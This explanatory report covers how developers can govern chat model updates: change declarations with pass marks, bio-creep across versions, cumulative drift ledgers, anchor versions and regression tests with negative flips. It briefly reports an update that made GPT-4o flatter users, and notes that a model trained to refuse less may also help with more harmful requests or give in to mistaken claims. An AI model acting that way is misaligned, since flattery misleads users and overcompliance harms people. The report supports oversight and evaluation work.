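The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but it makes a similar exception for changes planned in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under Article 43(4), a change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider, usually the company that sells the system, defined it during the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

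The Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. Technical standards might eventually do so, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

The exception also has little practical effect so far, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The rules will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

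Even then, the exception will fit chat models awkwardly. The Act regulates general-purpose models under separate rules, so the exception will matter mainly for high-risk products built on them. A company that sells a hiring tool that calls another company's language model can describe its own planned changes in the first assessment, but it can't predetermine how the supplier will later change the model.

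### A change declaration for a chat model

In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It recommends pass marks that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. A developer can apply most of this to a chat model by replacing "clinically meaningful" with "large enough to matter to users".

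Suppose a company's chat model, version 4, refuses 20% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. The company wants version 5 to refuse fewer of them. Its declaration could fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Update | Version 4 to version 5, through further post-training. The system prompt, tools and serving software stay the same |
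| Reason | Users complain about refusals of ordinary questions on medicines, locks and crime fiction |
| Approval | The release board approved these limits on March 2, before training began |
| Should change | Refusals of harmless borderline requests fall from 20% by 8 points, plus or minus 2. Test: 3,000 requests |
| Must stay the same | Refusals of harmful requests, now 97%, stay within 1 point. Test: 5,000 requests |
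| Must not rise | Sycophancy: the share of correct answers that the model abandons when a user objects without giving a reason, now 9%. Allowance for measurement error: 1 point. Test: 4,000 conversations |
| Everything else | No change intended. The behavior specification dated February 1 guides the response to any other difference |
| Test data | A separate team holds the test requests, and nobody trains on them |
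| Failure | If version 5 misses a limit, the company records the result and does not release it. A repeat test requires a documented fault in the first one. New limits require a new declaration and new approval |
| Notice | The release note gives the limits and the results |
| Scope | Version 5 only |

The approved change in the refusal rate, ΔB, is a fall of 6 to 10 percentage points (−10 ≤ ΔB ≤ −6). Version 4 refused 600 of the 3,000 harmless requests, so version 5 should refuse between 300 and 420 of them. A fall of 15 points would suggest that training had done something the company didn't plan, even though it would look like a greater success.

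The other two measures come from guesses about what that might be. The easiest way for a model to refuse fewer harmless requests is to refuse fewer requests of every kind, including requests for help with a crime. A model that learns to go along with more requests might also learn to go along with mistaken claims.

No test of limited size can prove that sycophancy stayed exactly the same. To test the requirement that it "must not rise", the company therefore has to choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as no worse than the reference. The margin here is 1 point. The release board, rather than the engineer who runs the test, should set it because the choice is partly a judgment about how much additional flattery users should have to tolerate.

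A serious loss can also be hard to see in an average. A 1-point fall in refusals of harmful requests means 50 more harmful answers in the test of 5,000. The board might reasonably accept those 50 if they are spread over minor topics, but not if they are all instructions for making weapons. A real declaration would probably need separate limits for the most dangerous categories, much as Fibresolve's maker checked subgroups of patients.

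The table includes a row on test data because a declaration doesn't help much if the training team can optimize directly for the tests it names, as OpenAI in effect did with user ratings for GPT-4o.

The approval comes earlier than the definition of a sanctioned change requires. The definition requires approval only before release, but by then the team has seen what it built and can write limits that its favorite candidate already meets. Training also usually produces several candidates, and if the company runs them through the final tests until one passes, that one may have passed by luck. The company should choose its candidate using other data and only then run the final tests.

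### A default for everything unlisted

The declaration sets limits on only three of a chat model's thousands of behaviors. Device regulators face a smaller version of this problem. IMDRF advises makers to verify that a modified device still meets requirements that the change may affect, even if they are not part of the change. A device maker can find those requirements in its own application. A chat model's closest equivalent is its behavior specification, which applies to all kinds of conversation.

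By default, anything the declaration doesn't list should stay as it was in version 4, so any other difference is drift. The company then uses the specification to decide what to do about it. For example, if version 5 admits uncertainty more often and honesty about uncertainty is a goal in the specification, the company can record the change as welcome drift and protect it in the next declaration. The company should correct an increase in flattery if the specification discourages flattery.

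The specification can't do this alone, because it gives few quantities. It may discourage flattery without indicating whether a rise from 9% to 10% is acceptable. Its writers also can't anticipate every behavior. Before GPT-5.1, a rule about how often to mention goblins would have looked absurd in any specification, so the habit of mentioning them would have counted as a problem only because no change was expected.

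Requiring "no change" isn't sufficient either, because it would treat improvements and faults alike and preserve every flaw in version 4. Version 5 will also differ from version 4 in many small ways, and an overseer can use the specification to help decide which ones deserve attention.

The declaration names a dated edition of the specification because a company that revises its specification during an update could otherwise make an unintended change in the model's behavior look compliant. The FDA gives plans version numbers for the same reason. If the company wants the revision to change the model's behavior, it should list that change among the intended ones.

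A default also needs tests behind it, as the Model Spec's untested guidance on sycophancy showed in April 2025.

### Where the comparison with devices breaks down

A medical device has a bounded use. Fibresolve, for example, is used to answer one question about one disease, and the FDA would not let its maker add a second disease under the same intended use. People use a chat model for legal advice, bedtime stories and help with a breakup, and developers want them to, so the company can't list every use that an update might harm. Many chat model updates are also too sweeping for a plan by the FDA's standards. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that an authorized plan is not blanket permission for new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement.

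A device also has measurable endpoints. A patient has pulmonary fibrosis or doesn't, and doctors agree on what the software is supposed to find, though they may disagree about a difficult case. But reasonable people disagree about whether a particular refusal was excessive. The 20% in the declaration describes how one set of graders judged answers to one set of 3,000 requests, and different graders or requests might have given 12% or 35%. The company can still measure change reliably if it keeps the requests and the grading fixed, but it shouldn't treat the result as the refusal rate that users experience.

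Ye and colleagues found that even experts can struggle to predict what training will do, so the company should expect its list of risks to be incomplete.

A declaration that is too broad can also authorize unwanted changes. OpenAI's aim for its April 2025 update was a more intuitive and effective personality. If a release board had approved that aim as a declaration, it would arguably have approved the flattery too, since an assistant that agrees with everything can feel very intuitive. Numerical limits don't solve this problem if they are too generous. A declaration that allows 200 measures to move by 10 points each looks thorough, but it authorizes a model that is 10 points worse on all of them.

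Device regulators have the same worry on a smaller scale. *PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that FDA official Jessica Paulsen advised device makers in October 2025 to restrict their plans to changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and to describe them in enough detail to give reviewers confidence. A narrow declaration is also the better response to uncertainty for a chat model. The company lists a few changes with tight limits, expects everything else to stay the same, and accepts that it will have to investigate many differences it didn't foresee. This takes more work after training than a broad declaration would, and some of the differences will turn out to be trivial.

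The narrow declaration also has a different purpose from a device plan. An approved plan lets a maker skip a later review, which is reasonable when the FDA has examined the tests in advance and they cover most of what the device does. Passing three tests can't justify skipping the other checks on a chat model, because it shows only that the intended change occurred within its limits and that two foreseeable side effects did not occur.

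The FDA is independent of the companies whose plans it reviews, but the release board in the example works for the company that wants to ship version 5. The company could at least give an outside party a dated copy of the declaration before training begins, so that nobody can rewrite it after seeing the results.

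## Choosing which earlier version to compare against

The example declaration allows version 5's refusal rate on harmful requests to be up to 1 percentage point lower than version 4's. That limit is reasonable for a single update, but if each of the ten versions after version 4 loses 0.9 points against the one before it, all ten pass and the refusal rate falls from 97% to 88%. In a test of 5,000 harmful requests, the tenth version would answer about 450 more than version 4 did.

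Nobody approved a loss of 9 points. The company reset its baseline at every release, so each comparison started from a standard that had already slipped. It could avoid this by keeping an anchor, an earlier approved version that serves as a fixed point of comparison. But if a company compares new versions only with an old, weak anchor, a new version can lose all the improvements made since then and still pass.

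### How acceptable losses add up

Statisticians who work on drug trials call this kind of decline bio-creep. A new drug sometimes only has to be non-inferior to an existing one, which means it can be slightly worse. If the next company tests its drug against that newer one, and others do the same, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the original.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same thing could happen to medical software under the change plans the FDA had proposed that year. They thought the risk was greater than with drugs, because a maker can change software quickly and easily. They also allowed for makers with bad motives. Companies have changed products without improving them to extend a patent, sell something supposedly new, or make it hard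 for competitors to compare themselves with a benchmark that keeps changing.

Software that sorts patients into sick and healthy has two main measures of quality, or endpoints: sensitivity (for the sick) and specificity (for the healthy). An update often improves one at some cost to the other, so a rule that both must improve would block many useful updates. Feng and colleagues therefore call a new version acceptable if no endpoint is worse than the reference version's by more than the margin and at least one endpoint is better. If m is the score on an endpoint k and ε is the margin, the new version must satisfy

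- m_k(new) ≥ m_k(reference) − ε_k for every endpoint, and
- m_k(new) > m_k(reference) for at least one endpoint.

This works well for a single update, but a chain of acceptable updates can lead to an unacceptable one. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and both endpoints start at 0.79. Each new version is 0.025 worse than the last on one endpoint and 0.0125 better on the other, and the endpoint that gets worse alternates:

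| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7900 | 0.7900 | | |
| 1 | 0.7650 | 0.8025 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2 | 0.7775 | 0.7775 | Acceptable | Worse on both |
| 3 | 0.7525 | 0.7900 | Acceptable | Worse on one, equal on the other |
| 4 | 0.7650 | 0.7650 | Acceptable | Worse on both |

Every two steps leave both endpoints 0.0125 lower. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one sees a modest loss and a gain each time, and never has a reason to object. Comparing version 2 with the original would let the reviewer reject it at once, because it improves on neither endpoint.

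A maker could do this without meaning harm. It might simplify the software to make it cheaper, use fewer measurements from each patient, or repeatedly tune the model too closely to its training data.

### Three approval policies

Feng and colleagues compared several rules for deciding which version a new one has to beat:

- **Reset** requires the new version to be acceptable compared with the latest approved version.
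- **Baseline** requires it to be acceptable compared with the first approved version, however old that is.
- **BAC**, short for "bad approval count", requires it to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

BAC also limits how many bad approvals the reviewer can expect to make. A bad approval accepts a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. In the simulations, the maker proposed one new version per round, and the expected number of bad approvals had to be at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds.

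The policy enforces this limit by treating the risk of error as a budget, which each proposal uses part of until it drops out of the window. If a maker spread a budget of 0.2 evenly over 15 rounds, each proposal would have at most about a 1.3% chance of wrongly passing, whereas Reset and Baseline allow 5% per test. A maker therefore gains much less from submitting many doubtful versions in the hope that one passes by luck.

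For each proposal, the tests run from the oldest approved version to the newest and stop at the first failure. This order suits honest makers, because software that is improving should beat its oldest version most easily.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times with a margin of 0.05 on both endpoints. In one scenario, a maker proposed the alternating losses shown above for 200 rounds. In another, which they considered more realistic, proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between 10 rounds of decline and 10 of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity and specificity of the last approved version.

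| Policy | Gradual deterioration | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 / 0.787 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Reset | 0.715 / 0.719 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Baseline | 0.779 / 0.778 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| BAC | 0.778 / 0.781 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

Under gradual deterioration, Reset approved about nine updates and lost about 0.07 on each endpoint. For sensitivity, that means missing about 7 more of every 100 sick patients. BAC approved about one update and lost 0.01 or less. Baseline did almost as well as BAC because the original version was a good standard in this scenario.

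Baseline did badly when the quality of proposed updates rose and fell. The original software scored only about 0.70, and any version that beat it on one endpoint and stayed within the margin on the other could pass, even after the software had improved a great deal. Baseline approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds, many of which undid earlier gains, and finished 0.05 below BAC.

Reset slightly outperformed BAC in that scenario. Feng and colleagues attribute this to Reset's looser error limit for each test, which makes it easier for a real improvement to pass. Reset also avoided bio-creep here, probably because both endpoints declined together, so a worse version had no gain to offset its loss and failed even against its immediate predecessor. Reset is most vulnerable when losses move from one endpoint to another, which can happen in chat models because many of their behaviors can trade off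 against each other.

### What the stricter policy costs

BAC approves good updates more slowly. In a scenario where every proposal improved both endpoints by 4% over the latest approved version, the software in use averaged 0.753 on each endpoint under BAC and 0.770 or slightly more under Reset. Approving every update without a test gave 0.790. When the maker retrained its model on increasing amounts of data, approving everything again gave the best average, though all the policies that allowed updates were within about 0.01 of one another. If most of a maker's updates are real improvements, waiting for proof delays their benefit to patients.

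BAC's guarantee also assumes that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. Milder changes did little damage as long as the versions' ranking stayed the same. Feng and colleagues then simulated versions that were worse than the approved one on average but better at certain times, as might happen if a disease looked different from season to season. BAC approved some of them while they looked good, and both endpoints finished at about 0.63, compared with 0.77 if the model had never been updated. The paper recommends checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using the policy.

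The limit on bad approvals also applies only within the window. If it covered the software's whole life, the allowance for bad approvals would eventually run out, and almost no update could pass after that. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling updates in between.

These are simulations of two endpoints, so they can't show how often real makers let their software decline. But small losses can add up in any product whose maker compares each version only with the previous one.

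### The anchor in US device law

US law already specifies which version to use in one kind of comparison between medical devices. Under 510(k), a common route to the market, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, its maker may have updated it several times since the FDA cleared it. Under section 515C(c) (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code), only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can serve as the predicate.

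Suppose the FDA clears a stroke detector with 90% sensitivity, and several updates under its plan lower that to 86%. A competitor with a new detector has to compare it with the 90% version, and so does the original maker when it applies for its next product. This way, losses under one device's plan don't lower the standard for the next device.

Section 515C(c) keeps updates from lowering the standard for comparison, but it has the same weakness as Baseline because it doesn't raise that standard when devices improve. If the updates had raised sensitivity to 94%, the competitor would still only have to compare its detector with the 90% version.

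The section also lets the FDA clear a plan under the 510(k) route only if the device would remain substantially equivalent to its own predicate, an older device, after the planned changes. The device must also be safe and effective without those changes, so a maker can't get a weak product cleared by promising to improve it later.

The version used for comparison can change, but only through a new FDA decision. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, an updated device can become a predicate once the agency has cleared it in a later submission. In that submission, the maker summarizes the changes it made under the plan. The FDA wants to understand how the device performs now but does not intend to review again whether each change was adequate.

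That saves work, but the quality of the new anchor then depends partly on how well the maker tested each update. This is a good reason for the FDA's advice to test an updated device against both the original and the last modified version. The plan's impact assessment can't replace these tests, because the maker writes it before making any of the changes and can only predict their combined effect.

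### Adapting the policies to a chat model

A developer applying the acceptability test to a chat model would first have to deal with the number of endpoints. With two, the requirement that at least one improve is a substantial constraint, and it is what rules out version 2 in the table of alternating losses. With 200, some endpoint will nearly always improve, if only by chance, so the requirement rules out almost nothing. The developer would have to rely on the margins, which makes the choice of reference version even more important.

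If the scores were exact, a developer would not need to compare a new version with every approved earlier one. Passing the margin test against all of them would be the same as coming within the margin of the best score any of them had reached on each measure. The developer could therefore keep a list of those best scores and check each new version against it.

The list of best past scores would be a demanding standard, because the scores may come from different versions. Suppose version 5 is the best at admitting uncertainty and version 6 is the best at refusing harmful requests. Version 7 would then have to come close to both scores, even though no earlier version did. Some of the best scores will also be partly luck, because of measurement error.

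Changing rankings are probably a bigger problem for chat models than for most medical software. The version that was best at answering short questions may be the worst at long tasks that require tools, and how people use these models can change within months. A developer that has kept the anchor version in working order can reduce the problem by running it again on recent requests instead of relying on its old scores.

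Record scores also make sense only for behaviors that should always move in one direction. A model should not get worse at arithmetic, but a company might deliberately make it refuse less, write shorter answers or show less enthusiasm. If the company compared the new version directly with the old one, it would count the approved change as a loss. It needs an anchor that accounts for the changes it has approved since the old version.

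### A ledger of authorized and unexplained change

A cumulative ledger does this by recording two things at every update: how much change the company authorized and how much it observed. The following example is invented. It continues with the chat model that refuses 20% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and version 4 is the anchor. To keep the example simple, the company allows an unexplained change of up to 3 points, both in a single step and in total. (The earlier declaration was stricter and allowed 2.)

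| | Version 4 (anchor) | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized change, in points | | −8 | 0 | −3 |
| Observed refusal rate | 20% | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Observed change since the previous version | | −9 | −1 | −5 |
| Unexplained change in this step | | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total authorized change since version 4 | | −8 | −8 | −11 |
| Rate expected from version 4 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 9% |
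| **Total unexplained change** | | **−1** | **−2** | **−4** |

Each step looks fine by itself. For version 7, the company authorized a fall from 10% to 7% and observed 5%, a 2-point difference that is within the tolerance. But if every authorized change since version 4 had gone as planned, the rate would now be 9%. The observed rate is 4 points below that, which is outside the tolerance.

The total unexplained change equals the latest rate, minus the anchor's rate, minus the sum of the authorized changes:

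U = B(latest) − B(anchor) − ΣA = 5 − 20 − (−11) = −4

The rates for versions 5 and 6 don't appear in the formula. If the company had mistakenly recorded 12% instead of 11% for version 5, the unexplained change would have moved from one step to the next, but the total would still be −4. The cumulative figure therefore doesn't get noisier with more updates. The company still needs to measure versions 4 and 7 well, using the same requests and grading for both.

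A tolerance that grew with every update would defeat the purpose. If the company allowed 3 points per update and added them up, the tolerance would reach 9 points by version 7 and 30 after ten updates, more than the 20% that the model originally refused.

When the total goes out of bounds, the company should look at all three updates. Version 7 caused only half of the unexplained change, so undoing that update alone would leave the other half in place. The cause might be a training method that the company used in all three updates and that makes the model slightly more compliant than intended. Fewer refusals of harmless questions may be welcome, but the same cause could also make the model more willing to help with harmful ones.

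The ledger can't replace the check at each step. If one update raises the refusal rate by 5 percentage points and the next lowers it by 5, the ledger's total is zero, even though users experienced two large changes that nobody approved.

The row for total authorized change is also useful. The release board approved a change of −8 points, then no change, then −3. The last change probably looked small at the time, but it brought the total approved fall to 11 points, more than half of the original rate. The board should see that total before it decides, because changes approved one at a time can add up to one it would never have accepted as a single proposal. Bio-creep also happens through a series of individually approved steps.

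Device regulators have begun to ask for records like this. IMDRF recommends that makers monitor cumulative changes and confirm that the growing body of evidence still supports the device's intended use. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) goes further in its draft guidance, *TGA Approach to Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Under "Cumulative drift management", it expects a plan to explain how the maker will monitor cumulative changes. The TGA may also ask for a history of baseline, incremental and cumulative performance, including any criteria the device failed to meet. These three performance measures correspond closely to the anchor, step and total figures in the ledger.

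The guidance is not yet final, and the TGA's consultation on it closed on June 5, 2026. Neither IMDRF nor the TGA sets a numerical limit on cumulative change, so each maker still has to propose its own.

### Retiring an anchor

An anchor eventually stops being useful. Users ask for things the old version was never built to do, or every recent version scores close to 100% on the old tests. A developer may also have authorized so many changes that the comparison is mostly adjustments. In the ledger, 11 of the 15 points that separate version 4 from version 7 are already adjustments.

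A new version's failure in a comparison with the anchor is a bad reason to replace the anchor. If version 8 is within tolerance of version 7 but not of version 4, the release team has an incentive to say that version 4 is out of date. Changing the anchor at that point has the same effect as changing the limits after seeing the results. The developer should therefore set the conditions for retiring an anchor in advance, or decide while no release is waiting.

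Feng and colleagues suggest a review every couple of years for medical software. That is probably too infrequent for a chat model like GPT-4o, which had five major updates in about a year. A review every year, or after a fixed number of releases, would fit that pace better.

Feng and colleagues also tested a variant of BAC in which a new version becomes the benchmark only if its maker shows that it is no worse than the current benchmark on any endpoint, with no margin for losses, and better on at least one. The maker then gets back some of its error budget. If approval alone earned this reward, a maker could alternate between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other, collecting approvals without improving anything. A chat model will rarely match its predecessor on every measure, so a developer would need to exempt the losses it had authorized. Even so, a version should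 become the anchor because somebody has shown that it is good enough, not because it is the newest.

Before changing anchors, the developer should run the old and proposed anchors through the same full set of tests and then close the ledger. In the example, making version 7 the new anchor would set the starting rate at 5%, and the 4 unexplained points would no longer show up in later comparisons. The company could correct them, carry them into the new ledger as an opening balance, or decide that 5% is a good rate and make it the standard from then on. If it accepts 5%, the record should still list the 4 points as drift that the company later accepted, because approval after release doesn't make a change sanctioned.

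Someone other than the team that built the new version should make the decision. For medical devices, the FDA decides at the maker's request. A chat model developer's nearest equivalent is its release board, which is less independent, so an outside auditor could also sign off after reviewing the closing ledger and the comparison between the two anchors. The signed record should give the date, the reason for the change and any unexplained balance, so that a later reviewer can follow the chain back to the first version.

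Some limits should stay the same when the anchor changes. A chat model developer could set permanent limits for its most serious risks, as Fibresolve's maker did with its overall targets. If it required every version to refuse at least 96% of harmful requests, ten small losses could never lower the rate to 88%, whichever version was the anchor.

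## Re-running known tests on the new version

Once a developer has declared the intended changes and chosen a reference version, it can start testing, usually with tests it already has. A regression test is one that developers re-run after a change to check that what worked before still works. Software companies have long relied on these tests, but several of the assumptions behind them don't hold for language models.

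### Regression tests in ordinary software

A regression suite is a collection of tests, each with an input and an expected result. An online shop might have a test that puts two $10 items in the basket, applies a 10% discount and expects a total of $18. After every code change, a computer runs the suite and lists any tests that didn't give the expected result. Programmers often add a test when they fix a bug, so that the bug can't return unnoticed.

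Writing out the expected result by hand is tedious when the output is long, such as a whole web page. A snapshot test avoids this by storing the output of the first run and comparing later runs with it. (Here "snapshot" means a saved output, not a fixed model version.) *Snapshot Testing*, from the documentation for the JavaScript testing tool Jest, explains that a mismatch means either that the code has a bug or that somebody changed the output on purpose and the stored copy is out of date. The test doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a programmer has to decide.

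In Jest, one command replaces the stored output of every failing test, including any that failed because of a real bug. Its documentation therefore advises programmers to fix bugs before running the command, and to keep the stored outputs with the code so that reviewers see each change to them. In general, an expected result should change only through a recorded decision. For a model update, the change declaration can serve as that record.

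A flaky test passes on one run and fails on another with no change to the code. Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, a post on Google's Testing Blog, that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result. Google required every test for a project to pass before a release, so even a small rate of false failures could delay good code.

### What breaks with language models

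A test that compares text exactly would fail a model for answering "It's Canberra" instead of "Canberra", and some requests, such as one for a condolence letter, have no single right answer. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argued in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that regression testing needs fundamental changes for language models because correctness can mean different things, small changes to a prompt can alter the result, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

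Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this randomness in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of its answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed. Most of that difference was probably real, but a test suite that required identical answers would have reported a failure even when the same version was run twice. Developers face a separate statistical problem in deciding how many runs they need to tell a real shift from noise.

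A fixed suite can also leak into training data. If the new version was trained on the test questions and their answers, it may still recite the right answers even though it has become worse at similar questions, and the suite will miss the decline. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing code generation on the 50 newest easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They then published their prompts and the models' responses, which let others check the work but also made both available for training later models.

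*RADE* recommends testing each update on both a persistent regression set and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. The persistent set makes versions comparable. The fresh set can also help expose memorization, since a model can't have memorized questions written after it was trained.

### The GPT-4 prime number test

In the best-known test from the first version of their comparison, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the model's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

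Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite" (not prime). They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when a model listed the possible divisors, it usually didn't check them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

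Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a smaller drop than before but still a large one. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it did barely better than chance.

The choice of composite numbers probably explains why the March version did well here and badly in Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, and more than half of the composite numbers in their range are even and so easy to recognize. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognize easy composites but defaulted to "prime" when no shortcut worked.

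The prompt had also told the models to think step by step. In March, GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, its answers averaged about 4 characters, and the instruction made almost no difference. Much of the decline therefore came from the model no longer writing out its reasoning. An overseer who saw only the accuracy score might have missed this change and looked for lost mathematical ability instead.

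A different prompt may restore a habit the model has dropped, but it can't restore an ability the model has lost. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites research finding that apparent forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds. But either change can break a customer's product, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to, among the hard problems in evaluating language models.

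### What replaces exact matching

In Chen and colleagues' coding test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly and passed LeetCode's tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, which made it unusable as submitted, although the prompt asked for code only. After the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed. The single score had combined an improvement in GPT-4's code with a decline in how well it followed the requested format.

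Developers can separate sanctioned changes from drift with a behavioral contract, a rule about the output that someone can check without knowing its exact wording. Format contracts are the simplest kind. A program can check whether an answer contains only code or is valid JSON (a standard format that other software can read), however the model phrases the contents.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a release process for customers built around such contracts. The customer writes down what its application requires, groups test prompts by the kind of risk they represent, and sets a threshold for each group. A gate blocks the new model, pending review, if any group misses its threshold, even if the overall score is high. For a coding assistant, the customer might require that more than 95% of the database code pass its tests, that every JSON output follow the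 format, and that no code fail a security check.

Chishti and colleagues did this by hand, running 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Code for databases and authentication stayed fairly stable, but structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next.

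Chishti and colleagues suggest that a silent infrastructure change may explain the last result. Chance could also explain it, since some prompts passed on one run and failed on another. The trial also mixed successive versions with models of different sizes, and a difference between Haiku and Opus isn't the effect of an update. Chishti and colleagues call the work exploratory and say they set their thresholds by intuition. The trial shows that contracts can reveal specific format failures, but it can't establish how often updates cause them.

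For qualities that a program can't check, a developer can use a graded rubric, a list of requirements with a score for each. A rubric for medical advice might give points for asking about symptoms, recommending urgent care when needed, and avoiding jargon. Two answers that are worded completely differently can both earn full marks. The grader may be a person or another model, but it must apply the same standard to both versions, because otherwise a change in the grader will look like a change in the model being tested.

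Even with a good rubric, a developer who compares only average scores can miss declines on individual items. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries from the open models Llama 1 and Llama 2, each fine-tuned for the task. The average score, based on word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the individual summaries scored lower than before. That figure counts even tiny declines, so Echterhoff and colleagues also measured their average size. They could see the declines only because they gave both versions the same inputs and compared the results item by item, a method called paired comparison.

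### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a developer tests both versions on the same 1,000 questions. The old version answers 800 correctly and the new one 840, but 60 of the old version's correct answers are now wrong:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Old version right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
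| **Old version wrong** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Total** | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rose by 4 points because the new version corrected 100 errors and introduced 60. The average shows only the net gain of 40. An update that corrected 40 errors and introduced none would also raise accuracy by 4 points, as would one that corrected all 200 old errors and introduced 160.

Researchers express the 60 flips in several ways, so a reader has to check the denominator:

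- *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all the questions, which gives a negative flip rate of 6%.
- Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the questions the old version answered correctly, which gives 7.5%.
- *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides by the new version's errors. The result, 37.5%, is the share of those errors that users would have avoided by keeping the old version.

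Real updates show the same pattern. Echterhoff and colleagues compared Llama 1 with Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers flipped from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu give an example from the Qwen family of open models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older version correctly chose the blue whale, but the newer one chose the howler monkey.

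Flips can also occur without any change to the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures those that result from replacing the component that searches for documents.

These losses matter because users learn what they can trust a model to do. After months of checking a model's work on leases, a law firm may have stopped checking it closely. If some of the 60 flips are on lease questions, the model's 100 new correct answers about chemistry don't help the firm.

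Negative flips also reveal a gap in the example change declaration, which limits only the overall refusal rate. Version 4 refused 4,850 of 5,000 harmful requests, and the declaration allows the rate to fall by up to 1 percentage point, so version 5 needs at least 4,800 refusals to pass. It could reach that number by refusing the 150 requests that version 4 answered while answering 200 that version 4 refused. The company should therefore also limit the number of newly answered harmful requests.

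Unlike a count of negative flips, *RADE*'s drift statistic can be computed without knowing which answers are right. It counts only changed outcomes, and reviewers judge whether the changes are good. But it can't detect a change in content when the type of outcome, such as answering or abstaining, stays the same. If both versions in the example answered all 1,000 questions, the statistic would be zero, even though 160 answers had changed between right and wrong. *RADE* recommends combining the statistic with a test of correctness.

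### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Many methods use distillation, which trains one model to imitate the output probabilities of another. Echterhoff and colleagues fine-tuned a small add-on to the new model, using the old and new versions as teachers. They pushed the model in training toward the old version's probabilities whenever it predicted the wrong next token, and toward the new version's otherwise. On HellaSwag, this reduced negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose to 79.5%.

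The method worked best when the two versions had similar accuracy. Between two Microsoft models, Phi 1.5 and the much stronger Phi 2, flips on the same test rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that imitating an old model may preserve its biases.

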